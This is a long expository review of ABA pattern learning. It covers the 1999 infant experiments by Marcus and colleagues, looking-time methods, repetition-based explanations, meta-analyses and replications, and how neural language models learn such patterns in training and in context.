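# Learning ABA sequence patterns from positive examples alone: infant experiments and neural language models

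## ABA patterns, infant listening tests and language models

An ABA pattern is a sequence of three items in which the first and third are the same and the middle one is different, as in the syllables "ga ti ga". Psychologists use such patterns to study how people, especially infants, infer a general rule from a few examples. Computer scientists use them to test whether neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a large number of internal values, can do the same. The learner usually gets only examples of the pattern, without an explanation of the rule or correction of mistakes.

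Marcus and three colleagues (1999) described the best-known experiment in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*. Each infant sat on a parent's lap and heard two minutes of synthetic speech made of ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga", "li na li" and "ni la ni". The infant then heard sentences made of new syllables. Some, like "wo fe wo", followed the earlier pattern, while others, like "wo fe fe", broke it. Because "wo" and "fe" were equally new in both, an infant who reacted differently to the two kinds of sentence had apparently learned something about the arrangement of the syllables.

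Nearly all the infants in 1999 reacted differently, and textbooks included the finding. But Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants across 30 laboratories and found no such difference. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can now easily do a version of the task. Given the text "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", they normally continue with "wo".

### The notation, and why the words are nonsense

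In these patterns, repeated letters stand for the same item, and A and B stand for different items. "Wo fe wo" is ABA, "wo fe fe" is ABB and "wo wo fe" is AAB. A letter can stand for any syllable, so A can be "ga" in one sentence and "li" in the next. An identity rule specifies which positions in a sequence hold the same item, whatever that item is. The identity rule for ABA is that the first item equals the third. Marcus compares such rules to the equation y = x + 2, which works for any value of x. The matching items are adjacent in ABB and AAB, but another item separates them in ABA, so a learner has to remember the first item until the third to notice the match.

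An artificial grammar is a set of rules invented to generate strings of made-up words for an experiment. Gomez and Gerken (1999), in *Artificial grammar learning by 1-year-olds leads to specific and abstract knowledge*, explain why such grammars are useful. In real speech, cues occur together. English words like "the" tend to begin a clause and to precede a noun, so an experimenter who swaps "the" with its noun changes both the word order and the stress pattern and cannot tell which change the infant noticed. Infants have also already heard months of speech that nobody recorded. With nonsense words, the experimenter controls everything the learner hears of the language.

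Gomez and Gerken's own grammar generated strings such as VOT PEL JIC. Infants of about twelve months heard ten of these strings and were then tested on ten new ones and ten spoiled ones, in which the first and last words were swapped (VOT PEL PEL PEL JIC became JIC PEL PEL PEL VOT). Each spoiled string has the same words and length as its legal partner, so neither the words nor the length can explain a difference in how infants respond. Adults have taken part in such studies since the 1960s. After a few minutes of exposure they can often tell new legal strings from illegal ones, which this literature counts as learning the rules even though they typically cannot state them.

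This kind of control also lets an experimenter rule out the rival explanation that infants rely on transitional probabilities, which measure how likely one item is to follow another. The transitional probability from x to y is the number of times the pair xy occurs divided by the number of times x occurs. In "The boy loves apples. The boy loves oranges", it is 1 from "the" to "boy" and 1/2 from "loves" to "apples". Eight-month-old infants appear to be sensitive to such statistics. The 1999 experiment paired each of four A syllables (ga, li, ni, ta) with each of four B syllables (ti, na, gi, la), which gives sixteen ABA sentences. In these sentences, each of the four A syllables follows "ti" a quarter of the time. The syllables "wo" and "fe" never occurred, so every transition in "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" has a probability of zero. A listener who tracked only transitions would therefore have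 no reason to treat the two sentences differently.

### How a looking-time test works

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers time how long they look at something. In the 1999 version, the headturn preference procedure, the infant sits in a three-sided booth with a yellow light straight ahead and a red light on each side wall with a loudspeaker behind it. The parent wears headphones playing music so that they don't hear the syllables and react to them. During familiarization, the two-minute exposure phase, the yellow light flashes and the sentences play from both sides whatever the infant does.

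Twelve test trials follow. The central light flashes until the infant looks at it, then goes out, and one of the side lights starts flashing. Once the infant turns towards that light, the speaker behind it repeats a single test sentence until the infant has looked away for two seconds or until fifteen seconds have passed. An observer, who also wears headphones, signals when the infant turns. Half the trials use consistent items, which are new sentences that follow the pattern from familiarization, and half use inconsistent items, which break it. The experimenters measure how long the infant looks at the light.

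Researchers use looking time at the light, which is unrelated to the syllables, to measure interest in the sound. Other set-ups use looking time in the same way. Many laboratories in Visser and colleagues' project showed the infant a checkerboard on a single screen, and a person or an eye tracker recorded the gaze. In *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026) reduce each infant's trials to one score, the share of looking time (after a logarithmic transformation) that went to inconsistent items. A score of 0.50 means no preference.

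A score above 0.50 is a novelty preference: the infant has tired of the old pattern and attends more to the new one. A score below 0.50, a familiarity preference, can also be evidence of learning, since an infant who could not tell the two patterns apart would have no basis for favouring either. Ferguson, Franconeri and Waxman (2018) relied on this in *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*. They showed three- and four-month-olds rows of dog pictures in an ABB or ABA order and then rows of new dogs. The infants looked for 10.56 seconds at rows that followed the familiar rule and 7.80 seconds at rows that did not, and the researchers concluded that the infants had learned the rule.

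Researchers usually predict whether infants will prefer familiar or new patterns using a model by the psychologists Hunter and Ames. In this model, infants who meet something repeatedly at first come to prefer it, then switch to preferring something new with further exposure. The switch comes sooner in older infants and later when the material is hard. This fits Ferguson and colleagues' result, since their infants were very young and the preference for the familiar rule weakened with age. However, *ManyBabies 5* (2023), a plan for a test with at least 1,280 infants, points out that nobody had tested the model comprehensively and that existing studies disagree about whether the switch happens.

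Some independent evidence supports reading both preferences as signs of processing. DePaolis, Keren-Portnoy and Vihman (2016), in *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty Responses to Words*, played 59 ten-month-olds words they probably knew and words they probably didn't. Infants with a preference in either direction were more advanced on separate measures of speech-sound development than infants with no preference. However, the study concerned known words, not patterns.

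Counting either a novelty or a familiarity preference as evidence of learning makes results harder to combine. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019) pooled twenty reports on infant rule learning, giving novelty preferences a positive sign and familiarity preferences a negative one. Most of the studies that found learning found a novelty preference, but a few found a familiarity preference, and the two cancel in an average. An average of zero could mean that no infant noticed the pattern, that some infants preferred novel patterns and others familiar ones, or that the infants noticed the pattern but had no preference. Even when infants show a clear preference, its cause is uncertain. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) list surprise, interest, confusion and preference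 as possible reasons for a longer look, and say that the tasks can rarely separate them.

### Positive and negative evidence

A child who hears "We went to the shop" receives positive evidence, an example of what the language allows. If the child later says "We goed to the shop" and a parent replies, "No, we *went*," the parent has given direct negative evidence by telling the child that a particular form is wrong.

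Suppose instead that nobody corrects the child. Over the months, the child hears people talk about past outings hundreds of times, and they always say "went". If the child drops "goed" for that reason, the child is using indirect negative evidence, which means inferring that a form is disallowed because it doesn't appear where one would expect it. The child may never have heard "We perambulated to the shop" either, but people were unlikely to say it anyway, so the child can infer very little from its absence.

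Familiarization in the 1999 experiment supplied only positive examples. Each infant heard sixteen sentences of one pattern, three times each, with no correction. Indirect negative evidence is harder to exclude, because a learner who expected a mixture might take 48 ABA sentences in a row as evidence against ABB. During the test phase, the infant heard both patterns, unlabeled.

### How a language model learns

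A neural language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A large model has billions of weights. In each training step, the model computes next-token probabilities for some text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The training procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Training on a large, general collection of text is called pretraining.

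The sixteen ABA sentences form a toy language with eight syllables. After "ga ti", a model that spreads its probability evenly gives "ga" a probability of 1/8, for a penalty of about 2.08 (using natural logarithms). A model that uses only the latest syllable can learn which syllables follow "ti" and reach a probability of 1/4 and a penalty of 1.39, but it cannot do better. A model that also uses the syllable before that can bring the penalty close to zero, so next-token training pushes a model towards using the first item to predict the third.

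The weights might achieve this in two ways, however. They might encode sixteen separate facts ("ga ti" leads to "ga", "li ti" leads to "li", and so on), or an operation that copies the first item, whatever it is. Both have the same penalty on the training sentences. They differ only after "wo fe", where none of the sixteen facts applies and the copying operation gives "wo".

Which of these happens depends heavily on how the syllables are encoded. One-hot coding gives each word its own input unit. With eight syllables, "ga" is the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), "ti" is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and no two syllables share an active unit. If the unit for "wo" never switches on in training, the network never learns the weights leading out of it. An alternative is to describe each syllable by features, such as whether its consonant is voiced, so that a new syllable can share features with old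 ones.

Modern language models represent each token with an embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that the model learns along with its other weights. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. An embedding is in effect a one-hot code followed by a layer of learned weights, so even an untrained token, one that never appears in training, has an embedding. Training has never shaped that embedding for use as an input, however. A new item, by contrast, is absent only from the examples of the pattern. "Wo" was new to the infants in this weaker sense, as they may well have heard similar sounds at home.

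The learning described so far makes lasting changes to a model's weights, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged. Suppose a user types "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" as a prompt, the text that a model receives as input. The model uses its fixed weights to compute next-token probabilities from the whole prompt. The earlier sentences raise the probability of "wo" because they are part of that input. The effect disappears if the user starts again with an empty prompt. The model can use earlier text this way because of how pretraining set its weights.

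### The questions in order

Whether the infants learned the rule depends on what we can infer from their looking times, whether other laboratories can replicate the results, and whether something simpler than an identity rule could produce them.

Whether positive examples can suffice in principle does not depend on the infant experiments. Every ABA sequence, such as "ga ti ga" or "li na li", also fits the broader rule "any three syllables", so a learner who starts with the broader rule will never meet an example that contradicts it. Something other than correction would have to favour the narrower rule.

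Another question is whether neural networks learn ABA patterns under conditions comparable to the infants'. A network with one-hot inputs trained on sixteen sentences has had far less experience than a seven-month-old who has heard speech since birth, while a large language model has been trained on more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Comparing either one with the infants requires deciding what each learner may start with.

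## Learning a rule: what the 1999 infant experiments tested

By the late 1990s, psychologists had evidence that infants track statistics in speech, such as which syllable tends to follow which. Some researchers thought this kind of learning might be enough for acquiring a language. Marcus and colleagues proposed that infants can also learn rules with open places that any suitable item can fill. Their English example is the rule that any plural noun phrase can combine with any verb phrase that has plural agreement. Someone who knows that "the three blickets" is a plural noun phrase and "reminded Sam of Tibetan art" is a suitable verb phrase can tell that the two together make a sentence, even without having heard it before.

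Earlier experiments could not show whether infants had learned a rule or noticed something simpler. For example, infants used to hearing two-syllable words pay more attention when they hear a three-syllable word. They might have learned the rule that every word has two syllables, or noticed only that the new word was longer than average. Gomez and Gerken reported in 1997 that infants could tell legal strings of an artificial grammar from illegal ones. But their test strings reused the words from training, so an infant could have reacted to a pair of words, such as VOT TAM, that had never occurred together. Marcus and colleagues therefore tested infants only on words they had not heard during familiarization.

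### The three experiments

Each experiment had sixteen infants. In the first, some heard two minutes of ABA sentences and the others heard two minutes of ABB sentences, except that the first six infants heard three minutes. The two sets used the same syllables, so one group heard "ga ti ga" and "li na li" where the other heard "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The sentences played in random order, with a quarter of a second of silence between words and a second between sentences.

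Both groups then heard the same four test sentences, "wo fe wo", "de ko de", "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko", each on three of the twelve trials. Since the groups had heard different patterns, "wo fe fe" was inconsistent for the ABA group and consistent for the ABB group. This controls for the possibility that infants find some test sentences more interesting than others. If they just liked "wo fe fe" more, the ABA group would look longer during inconsistent sentences and the ABB group during consistent ones. Instead, fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer during the inconsistent sentences, and the effect did not differ reliably between the groups.

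Marcus and colleagues then pointed out a flaw in their own materials. Consonants like "g", "l" and "d" are voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, while "t", "k" and "f" are unvoiced. Three of the ABA sentences in familiarization ("ga ti ga", "li ti li" and "ni ti ni") had consonants in the order voiced, unvoiced, voiced. The test sentences "wo fe wo" and "de ko de" have the same order, but "wo fe fe" and "de ko ko" do not. An infant could have learned this order and passed the test without noticing that any syllable was repeated.

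The second experiment kept the two patterns and replaced the syllables. Every consonant in the familiarization sentences was now voiced, as in "le di le" and "wi je wi", so the infants could not have learned an order of voiced and unvoiced sounds from them. The test compared "ba po ba" and "ko ga ko" with "ba po po" and "ko ga ga". Marcus and colleagues applied the same control to every phonetic feature on which the test words differed. Again, fifteen of sixteen infants looked longer during the inconsistent sentences.

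The third experiment compared ABB with AAB, using the syllables from the second. One group heard sentences like "le di di" and the other heard sentences like "le le di". Infants in the first two experiments might have noticed only whether a sentence contained an immediate repeat, since ABB sentences do and ABA sentences do not. ABB and AAB sentences both contain one, so that difference could not tell them apart. This time, all sixteen infants looked longer during the inconsistent sentences.

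| Experiment | Patterns | Infants looking longer during inconsistent sentences | Mean looking time, consistent | Mean looking time, inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 6.3 s | 9.0 s |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, phonetic control | 15 of 16 | 5.6 s | 7.35 s |
| 3 | AAB and ABB, phonetic control | 16 of 16 | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |

If the pattern had made no difference, each infant would have been equally likely to look longer during either kind of sentence. At least fifteen of the sixteen would then have looked longer during the inconsistent sentences in about one in 3,900 experiments. The analysis excluded infants who became fussy before finishing four test trials, so an included infant might have completed as few as four of the twelve trials.

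Visser and colleagues did not find this effect in their much larger sample. Even if the effect is real, what an infant must have learned to show it is a separate question.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Marcus and colleagues argue by elimination. For each simpler way an infant could tell consistent from inconsistent sentences, they name the feature of the design that rules it out.

The most obvious candidate is transitional probability, but it is useless here because the test syllables are new. During ABA familiarization, "ga" began twelve sentences (four different ones, three times each), and "ti" came next in three of them, so the transitional probability from "ga" to "ti" within a sentence was 3/12, or 1/4. The same calculation for "wo" to "fe" gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Marcus and colleagues count it as zero, but the choice doesn't matter, because "fe wo" and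 "fe fe" get the same value either way.

Infants could not have told the test sentences apart by memorising the familiarization sentences, because "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" both differ from every familiarization sentence in all three positions. Marcus and colleagues found that memorising sequences of phonetic features would have worked in the first experiment, but not in the second or third. Length and intonation could not have helped either, since every sentence had three words and came from a speech synthesizer.

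In the first two experiments, infants could tell the patterns apart by counting immediate repeats, because an ABB sentence has one and an ABA sentence has none. This would not work in the third experiment, where both patterns have one. Marcus and colleagues also report that, in their simulations, simple recurrent networks could not tell the two kinds of sentence apart. These networks are an early kind of neural network that reads a sequence item by item and predicts the next item.

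Marcus and colleagues conclude that infants extract relations between placeholders, of the form "item I is the same as item J". This conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, and they mention a further one in a note. An infant who listened only to the last two syllables could pass the third experiment, since "po po" is a repeat and "ba po" isn't. They answer that such an infant would have failed in an earlier study by Saffran, Aslin and Newport, in which eight-month-olds used transitional probabilities to pick out words from running speech. This answer is weak because that study gave a different task to different, slightly older infants, and an infant who can attend to a whole word may still attend mostly to the end of a sentence.

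The experiments leave a larger gap in the evidence about ABA. The third experiment, which best rules out the rival explanations, used no ABA sentences. The first two did, but infants could have succeeded in them just by noticing repeats.

### What learning ABA would require

Three items can be the same as or different from each other in only five ways:

| Pattern | Example | First = second | Second = third | First = third |
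| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | wo wo wo | yes | yes | yes |
| AAB | wo wo fe | yes | no | no |
| ABB | wo fe fe | no | yes | no |
| ABA | wo fe wo | no | no | yes |
| ABC | wo fe ko | no | no | no |

A learner who has fully learned ABA accepts any new sequence of that form, whatever the items are, and rejects the other four patterns. The identity rule "first equals third" excludes AAB, ABB and ABC. To exclude AAA, the learner also needs to know that the middle item is different.

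ABA and ABB differ in two columns of the table. The first item equals the third only in ABA, and the second equals the third only in ABB. An infant who notices only whether the second and third syllables match will pass the test whichever pattern came first, without comparing the first syllable with the third. After two minutes of ABA, this infant has never heard a syllable twice in a row, so "wo fe fe" is new. After two minutes of ABB, the infant has heard a syllable twice in a row in every sentence, so "wo fe wo" is new because the repeat is missing.

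This infant has still learned something from familiarization, but only whether the sentences contain immediate repeats, which is much simpler than the ABA pattern. A fixed liking for such repeats would have led one group to prefer the familiar pattern and the other the new one, and this did not happen in the 1999 experiments. Geambasu (2018), in *Simple rule learning is not simple*, did find such a liking in seven-month-olds, who were more interested in sentences with an immediate repeat whichever pattern they had heard before.

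Experiments with pictures suggest that this alternative is serious. *The roles of item repetition and position in infants' abstract rule learning* (Schonberg, Marcus and Johnson, 2018) reviews a 2009 study by Johnson and others that showed infants coloured shapes one at a time. Eight-month-olds who had watched ABB sequences could tell new ABB sequences from ABA ones. Eight- and eleven-month-olds who had watched ABA sequences could not. Both groups of eight-month-olds were tested on the same contrast, so the difference must come from what they learned during familiarization. The infants seem to have picked up the adjacent repeat when there was one and learned little from ABA.

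Infants did learn ABA in studies that showed them three dogs or three faces together in a row, where they could look back at the first picture. When items come one after another, as they always do in speech, infants must remember the first while taking in the second, and this may be why ABA is hard.

ABA against ABC is a sharper test because the two patterns differ only in whether the third syllable matches the first. Neither has an immediate repeat, so an infant who notices only immediate repeats could not tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe ko". Telling them apart requires some sensitivity to that match.

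However, an infant could tell ABA from ABC just by noticing that some syllable occurred twice, in any position, because ABA has two different syllables and ABC has three. That infant would fail to tell ABA from ABB, where a syllable also occurs twice. The best evidence would therefore come from infants who learn from ABA sentences and then distinguish new ABA sentences both from ABC and from ABB or AAB.

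### Studies of ABA against ABC

Gervain, Macagno, Cogoi and colleagues (2008), in *The neonate brain detects speech structure*, tried the comparison with newborns. Newborns cannot turn towards a light on demand, so the researchers used optical brain imaging, which shines near-infrared light through the scalp and estimates changes in blood oxygen from the light that returns. In one experiment, 22 newborns heard ABB sequences such as "mubaba" and "penana" mixed with ABC sequences such as "mubage" and "penaku". Their temporal and left frontal areas responded more strongly to the ABB sequences. In a second experiment, newborns heard ABA sequences such as "bamuba" and "napena" mixed with the same ABC sequences, and the researchers found no difference in response.

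The newborns' responses to ABB and ABC differed within the first few trials, which led Gervain and colleagues to suggest that newborns detect repeats through an automatic perceptual mechanism. The response to ABB then kept growing over the session, while the response to ABC did not. Nallet and colleagues (2023), in *The neonate brain's sensitivity to repetition-based structure*, argue that growth of this kind must come from the abstract pattern. The newborns never heard the same sequence twice, and the sequences drew on a large stock of syllables, so they shared only the ABB structure.

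Newborns also seem to register where a repeat falls. Schonberg and colleagues list a 2012 study by Gervain, Berent and Werker in which 66 newborns responded differently to AAB and ABC, and also to AAB and ABB, the contrast used in the third 1999 experiment. If the result is right, newborns can already make the distinction that Marcus and colleagues relied on most, but there is no sign that they can detect the ABA pattern.

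The failure with ABA is weaker evidence than the success with ABB. The two experiments tested 44 newborns in total, and a small difference in blood oxygen is easy to miss in a group of about twenty. Unlike these newborns, the infants in the 1999 experiments had been listening to speech for seven months.

Gervain and Werker (2013) tested whether seven-month-olds can detect repeats at a distance as well as adjacent ones, because languages contain both kinds of relation. For example, the verb agrees with the noun right before it in "The boy is playing chess", but with a noun seven words back in "The boy, whom I have never seen before, is playing chess". The infants could distinguish ABA from ABC, so the ability to detect repeats at a distance seems to develop between birth and the age that Marcus and colleagues studied.

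Kovács (2014), in *Extracting Regularities From Noise*, reached a similar result by a method that does not depend on whether infants prefer familiar or new things. Seven-month-olds in Trieste watched a screen with a white square on each side. They heard a made-up word, and a second later a puppet appeared in one of the squares. The puppet always appeared on one side after words of one pattern and on the other side after words of the other pattern. After 36 such trials, the infants heard eight words made of new syllables, with no puppet, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked first. Infants who had learned which side went with each pattern should look to that side, expecting the puppet.

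When the two patterns were AAB and ABA, infants looked to the correct side for new AAB words but not for new ABA words. When the patterns were ABA and ABC, infants looked to the correct side for ABA. Whether they learned ABA therefore depended on the other pattern they were hearing. Kovács suggests that infants who face two patterns learn the easier one and treat everything else as noise. On this account, ABA is harder to learn than AAB but easier than ABC, in which no syllable recurs.

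In a further experiment, Kovács changed the pitch of the second syllable in the AAB words, so that the two A syllables were no longer acoustically identical, while the two A syllables in the ABA words remained exact copies. Infants still learned AAB and did not learn ABA. Adjacency therefore mattered more to them than acoustic identity, and they must have treated a syllable as the same at two different pitches.

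These results are evidence that seven-month-olds can register a match between the first and third syllables. They also suggest that the ability is fragile, since an adjacent repeat in the same material is enough to hide it. The 1999 experiments used ABA and ABB, so the easier cue, the adjacent repeat, was available at test, and the data can't show which cue the infants used.

### Repetitions and edges

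Endress, Nespor and Mehler (2009), in *Perceptual and memory constraints on language acquisition*, propose that two basic mechanisms explain many results from artificial-grammar experiments. One detects when items are identical. The other uses the beginning and end of a sequence as anchor points for learning the positions of items. On this view, learners pick up regularities that stand out because of how perception and memory work, rather than searching through possible rules.

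This account easily explains the third 1999 experiment. An infant who has heard two minutes of ABB sentences has noticed that they end with a repeat, whereas "ba ba po" starts with one. The infant needs to detect repeats and remember whether they come at the start or the end, but doesn't need a general ability to form rules about placeholders.

The best evidence that edges matter comes from adults. Schonberg and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Endress, Scholl and Mehler that used seven-syllable sequences with a repeat either at the end (ABCDEFF) or in the middle (ABCDDEF). Adults could hear the difference, but they recognised the pattern in new syllables only when the repeat was at the end. "The sixth item equals the seventh" is no more complicated than "the fourth item equals the fifth", so a learner who could compare placeholders in any position should find both equally easy.

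Endress and Mehler (2009), in *Primitive computations in speech processing*, found a similar limit on rules that don't involve repeats. Adults could learn that the syllables in two positions had to come from particular classes when those positions were the first and last in the word, but not when they were inside it.

Schonberg and colleagues found something comparable in infants with four-item sequences. Eleven-month-olds failed to learn that a sequence contained a repeat, whether the repeat could be anywhere (AABC, ABBC or ABCC) or was always in the middle. Fourteen-month-olds learned both. Eleven-month-olds did learn which items came at the edges of the sequences with the repeat in the middle, so they were evidently paying attention.

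Other experiments suggest that learners are especially sensitive to repeats. Monaghan and Rowson (2008) describe work by Endress, Dehaene-Lambertz and Mehler in which people learned patterns of musical tones more easily when the patterns contained a repeated tone than when they depended on how the pitch rose and fell. A rule like "the second tone is the highest" also relates positions in a sequence, whatever tones fill them. If learners had a general mechanism for such rules, it's not obvious why "same as" should be so much easier to learn than "higher than".

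*Learning multiple rules simultaneously* (Gervain and Endress, 2017) compared how adults learn a repeat and a fixed syllable. Forty adults listened for less than two minutes to 36 six-syllable strings, which they were told came from a language called Martian. For half of them, each string began with "di" and ended with a repeated syllable. For the other half, the repeat came first and "di" came last. The participants then judged new strings, some of which lacked the "di", the repeat or both. They learned both regularities at once, but learned "di" more easily than the repeat, and regularities at the end of a string more easily than those at the beginning. Gervain and Endress take this as support for the idea that what stands out to learners determines what they learn.

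Sensitivity to repetition is also widespread among animals. Kovács cites experiments with rhesus monkeys, rats and bees. The results fit a basic perceptual mechanism better than a capacity that evolved for grammar, though Marcus and colleagues had left open whether the ability they found was specific to language.

ABA fits the proposal less well, because its matching syllables are not next to each other. But in a three-syllable sentence they are the first and last syllables, which learners should remember best. An infant who remembered and compared them could tell ABA from ABC. If infants do this, they should have trouble with longer sequences in which the matching items are both on the inside, such as ABCBD.

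### Whether a repetition detector represents sameness

Marcus and colleagues answered this kind of explanation in 1999. To recognise that "fe fe" contains a repeat, a system must store the first "fe" until the second arrives and then compare the two, and it must be able to do the same with syllables that were not in the examples. A device that gives the same answer for "fe fe", "po po" and any other pair is already computing "this item is the same as the last one", where "this item" can be anything, so calling it a repetition detector does not make it simpler. They pointed out that most neural network models at the time had no such machinery.

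Gervain and Endress accept much of this. They say that repetitions involve, among other things, some mechanism that compares two items, and they use this to explain why their participants found "di" easier than the repeat. The two sides agree that infants compare items but disagree about how general the ability is. Marcus and colleagues think infants can form rules over placeholders, with sameness as one example, while Endress and colleagues think sameness may be a special case that perception handles by itself.

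The difference matters for language because the rule that joins a plural noun phrase to a plural verb phrase does not require any two words to be the same. An infant with a good repetition detector and no other way of relating placeholders would pass all three of the 1999 experiments but could not learn this rule. The experiments with rising and falling tones support the narrower view, at least for adults learning from a short exposure.

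A more radical possibility is that infants respond to repeats without comparing anything. Bouchon, Nazzi and Gervain (2015), in *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain*, note that repeating a stimulus typically weakens the brain's response to it. If the second "fe" in "wo fe fe" produces a weaker response than the first, an infant could learn to expect a weaker response at the end of sentences in this language. This would carry over to new syllables, since repeating them would weaken the response too. The infant would then be sensitive to sameness without having a representation of it that they could use in other reasoning.

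Two findings from a 2008 study cast doubt on this explanation. Newborns' brains responded more strongly to ABB sequences than to ABC ones, and the response grew with exposure, whereas simple fading should weaken it. Bouchon and colleagues observe that repetition can strengthen responses when the stimuli are complex or degraded, which could explain the growth but doesn't support the fading account.

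The other reason comes from Kovács and Endress (2014), who built sentences from words that each had a pattern of their own. In a sentence of the form aba-abb-abb, the second and third words share a pattern even though they need not share any syllables. Seven-month-olds learned to recognise such sentences when the repeated word pattern was abb, but not when it was aba. Infants must apparently register the pattern of each word and then notice that two of the patterns match, which fading responses to individual syllables could not produce. Kovács and Endress say that their data leave open exactly which sentence-level pattern the infants learned, so the evidence is only suggestive.

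Hochmann, Carey and Mehler (2018) argue that researchers should ask, for each such task, which representation infants use to pass it. They ask whether infants could plausibly pass without representing any abstract relation, whether infants represent both "same" and "different" or only one of them, and in what format. Existing experiments partly answer the second question. Kovács also ran her puppet task with two-syllable words, in which the puppet appeared on one side after AA words such as "vava" and on the other after AB words such as "valu". Seven- and twelve-month-olds looked to the correct side for new AA words, but not for new AB words.

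An infant who treated "different" as a relation in its own right should have learned the AB pattern, but Kovács thinks that infants may hear a string of AB words as noise, with nothing in common. De la Cruz-Pavía and Gervain (2021), in *Infants' perception of repetition-based regularities in speech*, review this literature in terms of "same" and "different" and conclude that the ability to learn repetition-based rules is robust from birth. But ABA combines the two relations, because the first syllable must equal the third and differ from the second. If infants represent only sameness, the most they could learn from "ga ti ga" is that the first and last syllables match, and they should then accept "wo wo wo" as readily as "wo fe wo".

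## Evidence that infants learn such rules: replications and later studies

The debate over what infants learn from ABA sentences assumes that they react to the pattern. For about twenty years, most published experiments suggested that they do. Rabagliati and colleagues gathered the 63 experiments available in July 2017, which came from eleven laboratories and included 1,318 infants.

### Pooling the published experiments

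To combine experiments with different materials and procedures, Rabagliati and colleagues converted each result to an effect size, Hedges' g. This is the average looking time for the new pattern minus the average for the familiar one, divided by the standard deviation of the looking times and adjusted slightly for small samples. If infants look for an average of 8 seconds for the new pattern and 7 for the familiar one, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, g is about 0.5.

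Across all the experiments, the average effect size (g) was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. Visser and colleagues give values of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 for the three 1999 experiments. The average published effect was therefore about a quarter the size of the original effects, even though the average includes them.

The results also varied far more than chance alone would produce, so Rabagliati and colleagues looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with a larger or smaller effect. The effect was about 0.2 larger for spoken syllables than for other materials, seemingly because speech is meaningful to infants. Speech had no clear further advantage once the analysis separated materials that infants know or can recognise as communication (speech, faces, pictures of dogs) from materials like geometric shapes and plain tones. Age made no reliable difference.

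Patterns with an immediate repeat (ABB and AAB) had no reliable advantage over ABA, with an estimated difference of 0.05. Rabagliati and colleagues take this as evidence that infants learn rules with placeholders and don't rely on a simple repetition detector, which should do better with ABB and AAB. This argument is weak where the test compares ABA with ABB, because an infant who notices only immediate repeats can pass that test after hearing either pattern.

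A pooled average can also mislead if researchers leave their unsuccessful experiments unpublished. Rabagliati and colleagues checked for this with a p-curve, a plot of the p-values of all the statistically significant results. If none of the effects were real, these p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, whereas real effects produce many more values close to 0. The p-values of the 36 significant results clustered near 0, so selective publication cannot account for all of them. The test was inconclusive for the ten significant results with meaningless materials, and Rabagliati and colleagues think publication bias probably played a part there.

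The p-curve can show that some of the significant results reflect a real effect, but not which ones, and it doesn't correct the average effect size for null results missing from the meta-analysis. Visser and colleagues point out that meta-analyses generally report larger effects than preregistered multi-laboratory replications.

The same method gave strong evidence of a real effect in the 28 significant novelty preferences, but none in the eight significant preferences for the familiar pattern. Infants who have learned nothing will sometimes prefer one pattern by chance, and Rabagliati and colleagues suspect that most of the familiarity preferences arose this way. If so, results that depend on a familiarity preference, like Ferguson and colleagues' with three- and four-month-olds, are less reliable than they appear.

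### Tones, animal pictures and gestures

Experiments with other materials have had mixed results. In a 2007 study by Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson, seven-month-olds learned patterns from syllables but not from tones, musical timbres or animal sounds. Infants who had first heard the pattern in speech could recognise it in those other sounds. Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2016) found that seven-month-olds could learn from tones if they had first heard the tones used to communicate. Dawson and Gerken (2009) found that four-month-olds learned from tones or chords but seven-month-olds did not, and suggested that infants' learning narrows to speech as they grow. Frank and others (2009) found that five-month-olds could not learn from speech alone but could when they saw and heard the sequences together.

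Infants learned ABA from rows of dogs and faces but not from shapes shown one at a time. The layout may not be the only reason for this difference. *Infants learn better from left to right* (2017) also mentions the proposal that infants learn such patterns more easily from familiar things.

Each of these findings has a plausible explanation, but many of the explanations were proposed after the results were known, and nine of the twenty reports in the meta-analysis each tested fewer than fifty infants in total. Rabagliati and colleagues acknowledge that the inconsistencies, taken together, may mean that some of the claims are wrong.

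In *Infant Rule Learning* (2012), infants learned ABB but not AAB from gestures resembling sign language. In their own later experiment, Rabagliati and colleagues showed 63 seven-month-olds ABB or ABA sequences of such gestures. Beforehand, a third of the infants watched two people conversing with gestures, a third watched two people gesturing without communicating, and a third watched nothing. Only the infants who had seen the conversation looked longer at the new pattern (p = 0.037). Those who had watched nothing did not learn ABB, unlike the infants in 2012.

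Rabagliati and colleagues interpreted this as support for the view that meaningful materials help. But the three groups did not differ reliably (p = 0.23), so a significant result in only one of them is weak evidence that the conversation had an effect.

### A close replication in four Dutch laboratories

Unlike these studies, *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated the 1999 procedure with the original sounds. It was a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data and commits to publishing the study even if the result is null.

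Laboratories in Amsterdam, Leiden, Nijmegen and Utrecht repeated the second 1999 experiment, the ABA and ABB comparison with the phonetic control. Marcus let them use the original synthesized syllables. They tested infants with the headturn procedure until they had 96 usable sessions, six times as many as in the original. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds during consistent sentences and 6.60 seconds during inconsistent ones, a difference of 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds in the original.

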